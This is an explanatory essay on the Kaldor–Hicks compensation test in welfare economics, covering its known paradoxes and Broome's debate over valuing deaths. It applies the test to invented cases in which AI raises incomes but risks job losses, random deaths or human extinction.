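# Can the compensation test rank AI risks that could kill everyone?

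## What is the compensation test, and does it work when every loser survives?

The compensation test is a rule in welfare economics for judging whether a change that helps some people and hurts others is an improvement. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay. Economists also call the rule the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who set it out in 1939. It is the usual justification for cost-benefit analysis, in which governments add up the good and bad effects of a policy in money.

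Advanced AI could make people much richer, and many who work on it think it could also kill everyone. The compensation test relies on the idea of paying the losers, so it runs into trouble when a change leaves no losers alive to pay. But economists found serious faults in the test long before anyone thought of applying it to extinction, and those faults appear in ordinary cases where everyone survives. This section covers them first so that we don't blame them on extinction.

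### Where the test came from

The compensation test is less strict than requiring a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off. Feldman observes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that such a change would win unanimous support, but almost every real reform hurts somebody.

In the 1930s this became a serious problem for economists who wanted to give advice. HET Website's *The Paretian System* traces the dispute. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no one can compare different people's wellbeing scientifically, so choosing what is best for society is not part of economics. Roy Harrod replied that this would rule out all advice. His example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain. Economists had long approved of the repeal, but on Robbins's view they had no grounds to, because it helped people who bought bread and hurt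 landowners.

Kaldor's solution was to ask only whether compensation was possible. To make the case for repeal, an economist needed to show that the rest of the community could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off. Feldman quotes him as saying that whether the landlords should actually be paid was "a political question".

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared people's preferences to thermometers that each work on a different principle. An investigator who wants a single reading can substitute their own thermometer, which is unscientific, or average the readings, which requires weights that nobody has any reason to prefer to other weights. Kaldor's method is attractive because it needs neither approach. Hicks at first approved only of reorganisations that make nobody worse off. But he saw that any ordinary economic reform changes prices and so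 hurts either buyers or sellers, and he extended his approval to any reorganisation that would allow the losers to be compensated and still show a net advantage.

Eve wants to open a bar under Adam's flat and would pay up to $500 a month for permission. The noise would bother Adam, but $300 a month would leave him exactly as well off as he is now. The bar passes the compensation test because any payment between $300 and $500 would leave both of them better off. It is a Pareto improvement if Eve actually pays Adam, say, $400, but it passes the test even if she pays him nothing and the noise leaves him worse off.

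### Putting prices on gains and losses

*Trying to Value a Life*, by the philosopher John Broome (1978), describes a version of the test in which someone asks each loser to name the smallest sum that would fully compensate them, and each gainer to name the largest sum they would pay for the benefit. If the gainers' sums add up to more than the losers', the gainers can compensate all the losers and have money left over.

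Eve's $500 is her willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a loss. Adam's $300 is his willingness to accept, the least a person would take as full compensation for a loss or a risk. Both amounts are for the case where the bar opens. Economists call both the compensating variation, which is the payment that would return a person to their earlier wellbeing after a change. By convention it is positive for gainers and negative for losers, so Eve's is +$500 and Adam's is −$300.

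The equivalent variation is the payment that would affect a person's wellbeing as much as a change would, if it were made instead of the change. For Adam, it is the most he would pay to keep the bar from opening. If he has only $150 a month to spare, it cannot exceed $150 a month, however much he hates noise. Glick and Lozada, two critics of how legal scholars use economics, stress that a person's income limits what they can pay but does not cap what they would need to accept.

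The choice between the two measures can decide whether a project passes the test. Suppose the bar is worth only $200 a month to Eve, whether she is paying to open it or asking for money to give it up. The bar fails if the gainer must be able to compensate the loser, because Eve's $200 doesn't cover Adam's $300. But it passes if the test requires that the loser couldn't pay the gainer to drop the plan, because Adam's $150 is less than Eve's $200. Glick and Lozada credit the first version to Kaldor and the second to Hicks, although Hicks's 1939 article words the test much as Kaldor did. The standard version is the one in which the gainers would pay.

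In practice, cost-benefit analysts add up the compensating variations of everyone a policy affects. If the total is positive, they count the policy as an improvement.

All of this assumes that the losers still exist after the change, that money is worth something to them, and that the gainers can cover the full compensation out of their gains. Kaldor and Hicks were writing about trade, prices and monopoly, so they had no reason to spell out these assumptions. Broome's 1978 article illustrates the second one by imagining compensation measured in roses. No number of roses would make up for a major loss, so many worthwhile projects would appear to have an infinite cost only because roses are a poor measure of such losses. Money can measure much bigger losses than roses can, but Broome argues that it also fails for death, where the price comes out infinite.

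### Contradictions among the living

Even when all three assumptions hold, the test can contradict itself. Tibor Scitovsky showed this in 1941 with an economy of two people and two goods. The example below illustrates his mechanism with invented numbers.

Adam always values a loaf of bread as much as two bottles of wine, while Eve always values a bottle as much as two loaves. So we can score Adam's holdings at 2 points per loaf and 1 per bottle, and Eve's at 1 per loaf and 2 per bottle. We use the scores only to rank each person's own holdings, and we don't add Adam's points to Eve's.

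| State | Adam holds | Eve holds | Adam's score | Eve's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 loaves | 10 loaves, 10 bottles | 20 | 30 |
| Y | 10 loaves, 10 bottles | 10 bottles | 30 | 20 |

Adam gains and Eve loses in the move from X to Y. In Y, Adam could give Eve six bottles. That would put him at 24 and her at 32, and both would be better off than in X. So Y is an improvement on X.

In the move back from Y to X, Eve gains and Adam loses. In X, Eve could give Adam six loaves, which would put her at 24 and him at 32, and both would be better off than in Y. So X is an improvement on Y. Compensation is possible in both directions because in each state the gainer holds the good that the other person values highly, and can compensate them at little loss.

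Scitovsky called this absurd and proposed a two-way test, in which a change is an improvement if it passes and the reverse change fails. Under this test, neither X nor Y counts as better than the other. Fourteen years later, Terence Gorman showed that the two-way test can produce a cycle, in which each option is better than the one before it and the first is better than the last. We can show this by adding a third good, cheese, which scores 1 point per piece for both people.

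| State | Adam holds | Eve holds | Adam's score | Eve's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 cheeses | 5 cheeses | 95 | 5 |
| Q | 30 loaves | 15 loaves, 15 bottles | 60 | 45 |
| R | 5 loaves | 25 loaves, 30 bottles | 10 | 85 |

Q beats P because Eve, in Q, could give Adam all her loaves and six bottles. That would leave him at 96 and her at 18, both better off than in P. P does not beat Q, because no division of 100 cheeses gives Adam 60 and Eve 45.

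R beats Q because, in R, Eve could give Adam all her loaves and one bottle, leaving him at 61 and her at 58. Q doesn't beat R, because giving Eve everything in Q would bring her only to 75, below the 85 she had in R.

P also beats R. In P, Adam could give Eve 83 cheeses, leaving him with 12 and her with 88. R does not beat P, because even if Adam got every cheese in R, he would have only 90, and he had 95 in P.

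So each state is better than one of the others and worse than the other. A rule that puts P below Q, Q below R and R below P gives no ranking of the three. This is a more serious problem than incompleteness, because a rule that leaves some pairs uncompared can still be useful.

### Adding up the money makes it worse

In practice, analysts add up compensating variations instead of working out how to redistribute goods such as bread and wine. Robin Boadway proved in 1974 that a positive total does not guarantee that the gainers could compensate the losers.

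The same two people now share a fixed stock of 20 loaves and 20 bottles. At first Adam has all the bread and 10 bottles, and Eve has the other 10 bottles. A loaf costs $2 and a bottle $1, because only Adam holds both goods and he would swap one loaf for two bottles. Then the government takes 10 loaves and 10 bottles from Adam and gives them to Eve. Now only Eve holds both goods, and the prices reverse to $1 for a loaf and $2 for a bottle.

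At the new prices, Eve's holdings are worth $50. She could reach her old score of 20 with $20, so she would pay up to $30 for the change. Adam's remaining 10 loaves are worth $10. He could reach his old score of 50 with 25 loaves at $1 each, so he would need $15 in compensation. The total is +$15, so the analyst records an improvement.

But the economy has no more loaves or bottles than before. To make Adam as well off as he was, Eve would have to return everything she received, which would undo the transfer. The $15 looks sufficient only because the calculation assumes that Adam can buy loaves at $1 each until he has 25, when the whole economy has 20. The price would rise as soon as he started buying. If the government then reverses the transfer, the same calculation gives another +$15, for a total gain of $30, even though Adam and Eve are back where they started.

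Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, found that the totals are reliably consistent only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind, which real households do not have. Feldman, reviewing their work, concludes that inconsistency is the norm whenever relative prices change and people buy more of what has become cheaper. He adds that summing is safe if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same, or if people never switch between goods as prices change. One attempted repair, in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (2021), calculates the variations differently so that a pure redistribution gives a total of zero, as it should.

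### Dives and Lazarus

The contradictions might be tolerable if they arose only in unusual cases. A more damaging objection is that the test can approve a large harm to a poor person for the sake of a small benefit to a rich one. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) imagines Dives, a rich man in a castle, whose view is slightly spoiled by the hovel of Lazarus at his gate. Dives would pay a substantial sum to have the hovel removed. Lazarus is so poor that he would consider that sum more than enough compensation for moving somewhere worse. Moving Lazarus therefore passes the test, even if Dives pays him nothing and Lazarus ends up much worse off.

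The eviction still counts as an improvement under Scitovsky's two-way test, because the reverse change fails. Once moved, Lazarus could never raise enough money to persuade Dives to let him come back.

The test goes wrong because a dollar does more for Lazarus than for Dives. The test leaves this out by design, since including it would mean comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Broome answers that adding up unweighted dollars already makes that comparison, because it in effect treats a dollar as equally good for everybody.

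The approach Broome criticises is still in use. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the Kaldor–Hicks criterion to justify its estimate of the damage done by a tonne of carbon. The agency values lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and it assumes that this amount rises in proportion to national income. One Swiss life then counts for about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. Yet the agency gives every American life the same value, rich or poor. Broome would instead weight people's dollars, using a year of healthy life as the common measure.

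He also points out that Kaldor and Hicks claimed only that passing the test is sufficient for a change to be an improvement, not that it is necessary. So even on their account, a change that fails the test may still be good. Broome had already concluded in 1978 that if the gainers actually compensate the losers, the test can show that a project should go ahead but never that it should not.

The usual practice is to add up people's gains and losses in money. According to Blackorby and Donaldson, a policy needs a positive total to pass the test if the government can move lump sums between people, but a positive total does not guarantee that it passes. An analyst who approves every policy with a positive total will therefore approve some that fail the test. Rejecting every policy with a negative total treats failing the test as grounds for condemning a policy, which the test's inventors never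 did.

### Why keep it?

People still use the test despite these objections, partly because the problem Robbins raised remains. People disagree about how to weigh one person's wellbeing against another's, and an official who picks the weights is making a political choice that many citizens would reject. A socialist and a free-market liberal could both follow Kaldor and Hicks's procedure and get the same number, which is useful even if the number is less neutral than it looks.

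The better argument, to my mind absent from most of the criticism, is Hicks's own about keeping two questions apart.

Hicks's own argument is better. He wanted to separate the question of whether a reform makes society richer from the question of who wins and who loses. If people judge every reform by the second question, he thought, measures that would make society richer never get a fair hearing. So he advised economists to pair each reform with a compensation scheme that would make it roughly harmless, and to judge the two together. He was concerned about the losers, and wrote that past reforms had mostly gone through without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He also wanted economists to count the harm that the taxes needed for compensation would do to production.

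On this reading, passing the test means that a change creates enough extra wealth for a deal that everybody could accept. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, likewise holds that the test is best regarded as one of economic efficiency. This claim is more modest than Kaldor's, and the case of Dives and Lazarus does not refute it, because the two could make a deal and the wrong lies in moving Lazarus without one. Scitovsky's and Gorman's objections still apply unless one checks that relative prices are not moving much.

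Defenders sometimes add that nobody loses every time, so over a long run of reforms that each pass the test, most people should come out ahead even if they are never compensated for their losses. This is plausible for reforms like tariffs and railways, but less so for people like Lazarus, who start out poor and whose losses therefore always look small when measured in money. The argument also requires the losers to survive until the next reform.

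### Five cases

Five invented cases let readers compare different rules on the same facts. In each case, AI permanently raises survivors' average consumption by 50%.

| Case | What else the change does | Who is alive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | A tenth of workers lose their jobs | Everyone |
| B | One person in 100, chosen at random, is certain to die | 99 people in 100 |
| C | There is a 1% chance that all die | Everyone or no one |
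| D | There is a 20% chance that all die | Everyone or no one |
| E | Humanity loses control for good | Everyone |

In a world of eight billion people, cases B and C both carry 80 million expected deaths. B kills 80 million people for certain, while C has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. C and D are common risks, which strike everyone or no one, unlike independent risks such as car accidents, which strike people separately. The disasters in C, D and E are all existential catastrophes, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

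Risk was a problem for the test from the start. Hicks remarked that, taken strictly, his conditions for an ideal economy apply only after the event and make no allowance for risk. Case A avoids this problem because its effects are certain and nobody dies.

In a simple example, 100 workers each consume $40,000 a year. AI raises the average to $60,000, so the total rises from $4 million to $6 million. Ten workers lose their jobs and, before any compensation, consume only $10,000 each. The other 90 share the remaining $5.9 million, or about $65,600 each.

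Bringing the ten back to $40,000 a year takes $30,000 each. Many people value a job for more than its pay, so suppose each of the ten also asks for $20,000 a year for the loss of the work itself. The total is then $500,000 a year. Case A passes the test because the 90 have gained $2.3 million a year between them, so they could pay this and keep $1.8 million.

The change passes the test easily. Even if taxes were so wasteful that the winners had to pay two dollars for every dollar that reached a displaced worker, the bill would be $1 million, less than half of the gain. Without that waste, the change would fail only if each of the ten workers asked for more than $230,000 a year, nearly six times what they used to consume.

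This arithmetic treats consumption as a single good, which rules out reversals like the one between X and Y. Reversals also could not occur if AI made everything people value more plentiful, because there would be enough to reproduce any earlier division and add to it. This condition is close to the stronger standard Paul Samuelson proposed in 1950. Jobs get scarcer in case A, so reversals are not completely ruled out there, but the margin is wide.

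The test doesn't require the 90 to actually compensate the ten. If the 90 keep the whole gain, the ten live on a quarter of what they had, but the change is still an improvement by Kaldor's standard. If the 90 pay the ten what they ask, case A becomes a Pareto improvement and the objection about Lazarus no longer applies. They can do so because the ten are alive, have a use for money, and ask for less than the 90 have gained.

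## What does the test say when the change kills the loser?

Case A passes the compensation test because the workers who lose their jobs are alive and can use the money. In case B, one person in 100 dies. Broome worked out in 1978 how such deaths affect the test, and economists were still debating his article thirty years later.

He assumed for simplicity that death is immediate and that the victim cannot leave money to anyone. Money is no use to a dead person, so no finite sum would fully compensate the victim. The cost of the death is then infinite, so no gain to other people can cover it, and every project that kills somebody fails the test.

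This is absurd as advice. Broome imagines a project that would spare millions of people great suffering but is certain to kill somebody, and he denies that the one death must outweigh everything else. Large construction projects often kill workers, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should not build them. So either the cost of a death is not really infinite, as the economist Ezra Mishan argued in 1969, or failing the test is no reason to reject a project, as Broome concluded.

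### Mishan's way out

Mishan noticed that governments rarely know in advance whom a project will kill. They know only that it will slightly raise the risk of death for many people. Most people will accept a little extra risk for a finite sum, so he proposed adding up those sums and counting the total as the cost of the project.

Frankel and Linke (1991) give the usual illustration in *The Value of Life and Hedonic Damages*. A thousand workers each take a job that adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year and pays an extra $2,000 a year for it. Together they receive an extra $2 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk. The $2 million is the value of a statistical life, the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

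Frankel and Linke point out that reading that figure as the price at which a worker would agree to die assumes each extra unit of risk requires the same payment, all the way up to certain death. They know of no evidence for this assumption. A worker who takes $2,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk may refuse any sum for a 1 in 2 risk.

Mishan's method applies the compensation test to people's risks before anyone knows who will die, which economists call an ex ante test. Broome's infinite cost comes from an ex post test, which looks at the actual outcome, when everyone knows who has died.

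Mishan defended his method by appealing to a rule economists generally accept, that each person is the best judge of their own interests. If someone will bear a risk for a certain sum, that sum is the cost of the risk, even if the person overestimates their chance of surviving.

Broome is more critical of this history in his later *How to value a person's life* (2022). He writes that economists should have concluded from the infinite price of a death that they were using a bad measure, but they kept the measure and changed what they measured.

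### The names in the box

Broome's main objection is that a project that will kill some number of people will kill them whether or not anyone knows who they are. Suppose a government proposes to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal if untreated. Only a government laboratory can diagnose the disease, and some patients are waiting for their results.

If the results arrive tomorrow, today each patient knows only that they might be ill. They may all accept modest compensation, in which case the closure passes the compensation test. Tomorrow, those who have the disease will refuse any sum, however large, so the same closure will fail.

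Or suppose a computer has already printed the names and put them in a sealed box. The closure passes the test as long as nobody opens the box. In a third version, officials have read the names but haven't told the patients, so the officials can still buy everyone's agreement cheaply.

Broome then compares a project that will kill one person whom we can name with a project that will kill a thousand people whom we can't. Mishan's method gives the first an infinite cost and the second a finite one, so it favours killing the thousand. Broome adds that people may ignore a risk as small as 1 in 10 million and ask nothing for bearing it. The method could then assign no cost to a project that kills five people at random in a country of 50 million.

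These examples vary in strength. The last one depends on people rounding a small risk down to zero, which is a reason to distrust their judgement of small risks under any test. Mishan's supporters could answer the example of officials who hide the names by requiring governments to tell people what they know. The version in which the results arrive tomorrow is harder to answer, because the verdict still reverses overnight even though nobody is hiding anything.

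The choice between one death and a thousand counts against Mishan's view, but it doesn't favour the after-the-fact test, because that test gives both projects an infinite cost and so cannot rank them. To prefer one death to a thousand, we have to count deaths or lost wellbeing, and the compensation test does neither.

Broome also has a more direct argument. Economists justify the test by saying that compensation can leave nobody worse off, but once the project is finished and everyone has received their money, the person who died is plainly worse off. The government also has better information than people's attitudes to risk. It doesn't know who will die, but it knows that somebody will, and that this person would refuse any finite sum if they knew. So it can work out the after-the-fact cost in advance. This argument requires that somebody is sure to die, as in case B, so it does not carry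 over directly to a common risk like case C, which will probably kill nobody.

### What Broome concluded

Every project that kills somebody fails the test, but Broome thought that failing proves nothing. He concluded that the test can "never be used to evaluate any project which causes death", not that such projects are wrong or that a life has infinite value. Anyone who wants to know whether such a project is good needs another method.

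His comparison of money with roses suggested that money is too weak a measure for a death. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, thinks the real difficulty is that money loses its value to the victim because the victim dies, whereas roses are worth the same whatever loss they make up for. She offers a better comparison, in which a rare rose that needs sun to live compensates someone for a rainy day. The rose lasts a few hours in a drizzle but only seconds in a downpour, so it is worth least when the loss is greatest.

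### Infinity times zero

Some economists use cost-benefit analysis to estimate whether a project raises total wellbeing. They rank outcomes with a social welfare function, which combines everyone's wellbeing, in the simplest case by adding it up. Broome does not endorse this approach, but he shows that these economists need not worry about the infinite cost. To convert a person's compensation into wellbeing, they must multiply it by how much good an extra dollar does that person after the change. For a dead person, the compensation is infinite and the extra dollar does no good. Infinity times zero has no definite value, so the loss of wellbeing may be finite.

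A simple model in Hammitt and Treich (2007), *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, illustrates this. Suppose a person has $100,000, would be sure to survive without the change, benefits equally from every dollar while alive, and gets no benefit from money after death.

| Added risk of death | Compensation needed | Chance of living to spend it | Compensation × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
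| 1% | $1,010 | 99% | $1,000 |
| 40% | $66,667 | 60% | $40,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | 10% | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $99.9 million | 0.1% | $99,900 |
| Certain death | No finite sum | 0 | Undefined |

To make up for a 40% risk, the person must end up with $166,667 if they live, because a 60% chance of that is worth the same to them as $100,000 for sure. As the risk approaches 100%, the compensation grows without limit, but the loss of wellbeing (last column) only approaches $100,000, the most this person could lose.

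The first row comes close to that figure, since $1,010 for a 1% risk scales to $101,000 for a whole life. So the price of a small risk can be a good guide to how much wellbeing a death destroys. Linnerooth defends Mishan's method on roughly this ground, but only for small risks. Broome claimed in 1978 that the before-the-fact figure was "no sort of approximation at all" to the after-the-fact one. He was right about compensation but not about wellbeing. In his 2022 lecture he accepts that what people ask for bearing a risk is some evidence of how they value their lives, as long as analysts adjust for how much money is worth to each person.

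Broome's 1978 article also suggests using the equivalent variation, which here is the sum whose loss beforehand would leave the person as badly off as death would. The person is alive when they lose the money, so a dollar is still worth something to them and the multiplication works. Broome calls the idea "conceptually staggering" and sees no real prospect of using it. Linnerooth shows that the sum is finite only if there is some level of debt at which the person would be indifferent between living and dying. For someone who would rather live however much they owed, the equivalent variation is infinite too.

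### A price in advance and none afterwards

Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, had already described how a loss can have a finite price before it happens but no finite price afterwards. They studied irreplaceable goods, which are things the owner can't buy an equivalent of, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a spouse. The ransom for such a good is the most the owner would pay to keep it, and the compensation is the least that would make up for losing it. The owner's wealth limits the ransom but not the compensation.

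The gap between the ransom and the compensation depends on how much good money can do after the loss. Suppose an owner has $100,000 and, as in one of Cook and Graham's examples, the loss makes every dollar less useful by the same proportion. If a dollar does half as much good afterwards, the ransom is $50,000 and the compensation is $100,000. If it does a hundredth as much, the ransom is $99,000 and the compensation is $9.9 million. If the loss is the owner's own death and money then does nothing for them, they would pay the whole $100,000 to prevent it, and no compensation would be enough.

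Cook and Graham also considered small changes in the risk of losing the good. Suppose someone can buy insurance at fair odds and would pay more to keep the good if they were richer. The price they put on a small change in risk, divided by the change in probability, then lies between the ransom and the compensation, so it can be finite even when the compensation is infinite. Mishan's method and Broome's objection therefore both use genuine prices, the first for a risk of death and the second for certain death.

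Because of this gap, a project can fail the test even if it saves far more people than it kills. Suppose a project would rescue a thousand people from certain death and kill one other person. If the test is applied after the fact, the project fails, because the thousand can offer no more than everything they own and no finite sum would compensate the person who dies.

### The replies

The *Journal of Public Economics* published Broome's article and, in 1979, three replies to it. The first reply was *Trying Again to Value a Life*, by James Buchanan and Roger Faith. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes them as holding that the only test of whether one project is better than another for everyone is the "expressed or revealed unanimity of all persons affected". Usher sides with them against Broome.

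If everybody knows the odds and agrees to take a risk, it seems high-handed for an economist to overrule them because one of them would have refused with better information. But in Broome's examples everyone agrees today, and the victim would refuse tomorrow, once the names are known. Buchanan and Faith therefore need a reason to count today's agreement. Their case is strongest when nobody could have learned more before the decision, and weakest when the government already has the victims' names. It doesn't support a project with a known victim, because the victim would vote against it.

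Jones-Lee (1979), in *Why Broome does not sweep clean*, attacked the assumption that victims cannot leave money to anyone. According to Linnerooth, he argued that people who care about their dependants and can provide for them still have a use for money paid after their death. She agrees, but doubts that this changes much, since people may think their families need them more than their money.

The compensation for a death can be finite if the person can leave the money to heirs. Cook and Graham repeat Mishan's example of a man so poor that his family may starve, who might be willing to die for a sum that would save them. Hammitt and Treich consider people who value a dollar left to their heirs exactly as much as a dollar they spend themselves. For these people, compensation rises in proportion to the risk, up to certain death, so the total is the same whether or not anyone knows who will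 die. But if no inheritance, however large, would make up for a person losing their own life, the compensation is still infinite.

Broome's other simplifying assumption was that death comes at once. Fleurbaey, Leroux and Ponthiere (2014), in *Compensating the dead*, accept that nobody can compensate people after they have died young, but argue that society can do so in advance by encouraging everyone to consume more early in life. Fleurbaey, Leroux and colleagues (2021), in *Premature deaths, accidental bequests and fairness*, find that a government that gives priority to whoever ends up worst off should subsidise what people who die early leave to their children. Both schemes can reduce the loss, but neither guarantees the full compensation that the test requires.

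The third reply was a two-page note by Williams (1979), *A note on 'trying to value a life'*. Frankel and Linke later reviewed the whole exchange and found that the participants seemed to agree with Broome's premise that a typical person facing certain death would ask for an indefinitely large sum. But most of them still thought it entirely appropriate to use the prices of small risks in cost-benefit studies, which was the practice Broome was attacking.

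Alistair Ulph came back to the problem in the same journal in 1982. According to Hammitt and Treich, he blamed the paradox on a utilitarian way of adding up wellbeing, but their own example points to the adding up of unweighted money instead. Two people have $100,000 each, and a project would give each $30,000 but add an average 20% risk of death. If neither knows more than that, each needs $25,000 in compensation for the risk, so the project passes. Now suppose they learn that one of them faces a 40% risk and the other faces none. The first needs $66,667, the two together gain only $60,000, and the project fails. Yet their average expected wellbeing is the same in both versions and higher than it would be without the project, so adding up wellbeing favors the project both times. The example also shows that Broome's problem doesn't depend on anyone facing certain death.

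### Case B

Take 100 people who each consume $40,000 a year. In case B one of them dies, and the other 99 consume $60,000 each.

Before the outcome is known, everyone faces the same 1% risk of death and the same prospect of an extra $20,000 a year. For someone with 30 years left to live, the extra income totals $600,000, ignoring discounting. Case B therefore passes if people would accept less than $600,000 for a 1% risk of death, or $60 million per expected death. Frankel and Linke list 24 estimates of the value of a statistical life, which average $3.5 million in 1986 dollars and go no higher than $14.9 million. Prices have roughly tripled since then, so the highest estimate is now about $45 million, still below $60 million. Case B passes without any compensation, because everyone's prospects improve.

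After the fact, the 99 survivors gain $1.98 million a year between them, but none of it can compensate the person who died. On Broome's assumptions, case B fails the test however rich AI makes the survivors. Failing the test doesn't show that case B is a bad change.

I don't think passing the test before the fact settles the matter either. A pass means that everyone would accept the gamble if they knew only the odds. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that a policy need not be better just because it improves every individual's prospects. They focus on choices where the option that looks better for each person in advance leaves those who end up worst off much worse off, and case B can be such a choice.

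In case B, an average of 99 in 100 of a victim's children and friends survive, and the survivors are rich enough to provide for them. If a victim cares enough about those people, a finite payment to them could fully compensate the victim, and the after-the-fact test could then pass case B as well.

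## What happens to the test when everyone could die at once?

Case C gives each person the same 1% risk of death as case B, but in case C either everyone dies or no one does. If the disaster happens, it kills each victim's children and friends, as well as everyone who was supposed to pay.

### No one left to pay or be paid

Any death removes the person who should receive the compensation. In case B there are still some ways round this, and the most promising is to pay the victim's heirs. Mishan, whom Cook and Graham quote, noted that someone with no dependants or needy friends would have little reason to accept such a deal. If a victim in case B wants to provide for three people, the chance that all three also die is about one in a million. In case C, nobody dies unless everybody does, so no heirs would survive to be paid.

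*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes this difference with a simple model. Each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying individually, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person values consumption *t* years from now in proportion to the chance of being alive to enjoy it, which is (1 − *m*)ᵗ × (1 − *M*)ᵗ. Both risks reduce that value in the same way, so it makes no difference to this person whether they die alone or with everyone else. But for a large family whose births replace its deaths, *m* drops out and only (1 − *M*)ᵗ remains.

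Suppose *m* is 1% and *M* is zero. A selfish person then has a 61% chance of being alive in 50 years, while the family stays the same size. If *M* is 1% and *m* is zero, the person and the family both have a 61% chance of surviving that long. Children are therefore a hedge against one's own death but not against extinction.

Extinction also eliminates the people who would pay the compensation. After case B, the survivors have plenty of money, and the only difficulty is finding someone to give it to. After extinction, nobody has gained anything. Someone who would accept death in exchange for a large enough donation to cancer research has a finite price, which the survivors in case B could pay. In case C, nobody would be left to make the donation, and there would be no patients to benefit from it.

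Extinction also removes anyone who could put the mistake right. Kaldor left payment to politicians, who can change their minds, so a government that refuses to compensate the losers this year may still compensate them in ten years. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh observes that most of economics is about mistakes people can recover from, but after extinction there is "no later generation to repair the damage".

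Some repairs don't involve compensation. *Harming Irreparably* (DeMartino 2015) argues that money cannot make up for many serious harms, and that some of these call for an apology or a public honour instead. After case B, the survivors could at least mourn the 80 million dead and look after their families. That would not satisfy the compensation test, but it is better than nothing, and extinction would rule it out too.

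### Whose losses count?

To apply the test, an analyst needs a list of the people whose gains and losses matter. In case A, the same people are alive before and after the change, so the list can be drawn up at either time. When a change kills people, the two lists differ, and the choice between them can determine the test's result.

Suppose the list covers only people alive afterwards. After extinction the list is empty, so there are no losers to compensate and no gainers either. Certain extinction therefore counts as a change that neither harms nor benefits anyone. Case C, which gambles on extinction, passes the test because the only outcome with anyone on the list is the good one, in which everyone is 50% richer. It would still pass if the chance of extinction were 99%.

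This way of counting also gives absurd results when only some people die. Imagine an island where 100 people share $4 million a year from an oil well that needs no workers. If half of them die, the survivors' incomes double from $40,000 to $80,000. The deaths are an improvement if we count only the survivors. The Black Death would also count as an improvement, since it killed about a third of Europeans and wages in England and elsewhere rose afterwards.

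If the list covers everyone alive when the decision is made, extinction has eight billion losers. It fails the test as badly as any outcome could, because on Broome's assumptions no finite sum would compensate even one of them, and nobody would be left to pay it.

The test needs this second list because compensation means restoring a person to where they were. Feldman describes the payments as leaving everyone as well off after the reform as they were before it. Broome describes the aim as leaving nobody "worse off than when he started". Both compare how well off each person is with how well off they were before, so the list has to include everyone who was there at the start. Leaving out the dead would exclude the people with the largest losses.

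A person who dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived happily to 80 has had a worse life than they could have had. We can say this even if someone objects that the dead have no level of wellbeing and so can't be worse off than before. Broome found it odd to talk about the wellbeing of a dead person, and suggested imagining that the evaluation takes place "just as the chopper falls", but it may be simpler to compare whole lives. Whether people who would never be born can lose anything is a separate question, and neither list includes them.

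### The same odds for each person

Cases B and C have the same 80 million expected deaths, but in case C there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

Case B would change little if it gave each person a separate 1% risk instead of fixing the number of deaths. With so many people, the total would almost certainly fall within 30,000 of 80 million. Independent risks to a large population produce a predictable number of deaths, but the outcome of a shared risk stays uncertain however many people share it.

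Before the fact, a selfish person has no reason to care about the differences between case B and case C. In both cases they face a 1% risk of death and a 99% chance of being richer, so they would ask for the same compensation. If case B passes the before-the-fact test, case C passes too.

People who care about others may see a difference between separate and shared risks, though they could prefer either. Growiec and Prettner quote the economist Arthur Robson, who holds that a gamble people take separately is better than one they take together at the same odds. His reason is evolutionary, since separate gambles leave survivors to carry on the family line.

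But separate gambles also leave survivors to grieve. Someone with 100 friends and relatives has a 63% chance of losing at least one of them in case B and only a 1% chance in case C, although on average one of the 100 dies in either case. Someone who cares most about some of their family surviving should prefer case B, while someone who most dreads burying a child might prefer case C. So people who think about their descendants would probably ask for more money to accept a common risk, but it isn't obvious that everyone would.

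### Is anyone exploiting ignorance?

Broome objects that the before-the-fact test takes advantage of people's ignorance. His objection fits case B very well, because 80 million particular people are going to die and don't know it.

The objection fits case C much less well. Here Broome's sealed box would contain either every name or none, and most likely none, so opening it would not separate a few people who will die from a majority who will survive. Members of the government are at risk too.

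Part of the objection still holds, however. Broome thought it wrong to rely on ignorance that further research could remove. Whether an AI system would kill everyone may depend on facts about the system that are already settled but not yet known. In that case the 1% reflects people's ignorance, and they may be able to learn more before going ahead.

The first nuclear test raised the same problem. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945 with some doubt remaining. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense there was never any risk, but the people in charge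 did not know that when they made the choice for everyone.

The complaint about ignorance is stronger still if the decision-makers know more than the people at risk. If the developers of an AI system privately put the chance of extinction at 20% and the public believes it is 1%, the public will accept too little compensation for the risk. This resembles Broome's case of the officials who have read the names and kept quiet, except that the developers would die too.

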